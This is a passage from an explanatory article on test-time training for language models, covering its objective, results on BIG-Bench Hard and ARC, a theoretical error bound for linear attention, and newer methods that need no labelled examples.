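$$\min_\theta\; \sum_j -\log p(y_j \mid D_{-j},\, x_j;\ \theta)$$

Here $D_{-j}$ is all the demonstrations except the $j$-th, in random order. The full method also trains on the labels inside $D_{-j}$. It changes only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights that is easy to remove.

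On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% with no examples and 50.5% with ten in the prompt. Test-time training (TTT) on the same ten examples raised this to 57.8%. Training on each example separately reached only 51.5%, which suggests that most of the gain came from adapting how the model uses examples rather than from storing their labels. TTT lowered accuracy on some tasks, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions, where it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

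The gain was larger on ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, where an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. But the researchers also trained on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the puzzles and had the model vote among its answers to different versions. In a smaller test, the model solved fewer than half as many puzzles when the copies were left out of training. The copies show that a rule still holds when the grid is turned, which the demonstrations don't. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes test-time training (TTT) as a dominant approach among that year's language-model entries, though newer systems have long since passed those scores.

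BIG-Bench Hard provides the cleaner evidence because it involved no such copies. An exact Bayesian predictor with the right prior would gain nothing from TTT, because its predictions would already be optimal. The gradient steps reuse the same ten examples, so if these steps help, either the forward pass left some of the evidence unused or pretraining gave the model a poor prior for these tasks, and the experiment can't show which.

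Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, calculated the gain for one layer of linear attention on noiseless regression. With $n$ examples in the context, $k$ more for a single gradient step and $d$ input variables, the error falls by about

$$\frac{k}{k+d}\left(\frac{d}{n+d}\right)^3$$

on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. If $n$, $k$ and $d$ are equal and large, the error drops from 0.50 to 0.44. A layer pretrained for prompts twice as long could reach 0.33 by taking all the examples as context, so the gradient step is not the best use of them here. It is more useful when the new task is unlike those in pretraining. For TabPFN, the network for tables, TTT cut the number of examples needed in the context by a factor of three to five.

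Later methods do not need labelled examples. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, update a small set of weights on the text of the prompt, which raised four models' scores on a long-context test by 2.9 to 4.1 points. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) takes gradient steps on a model's own attempts at a problem before the model gives a final answer. The paper's rationale is that language models retrieve knowledge more reliably from their parameters than through attention over long distances. Lampinen and colleagues' results on reversed facts instead favour attention. Both could be right if attention is better at relating facts but loses this advantage as the context grows.
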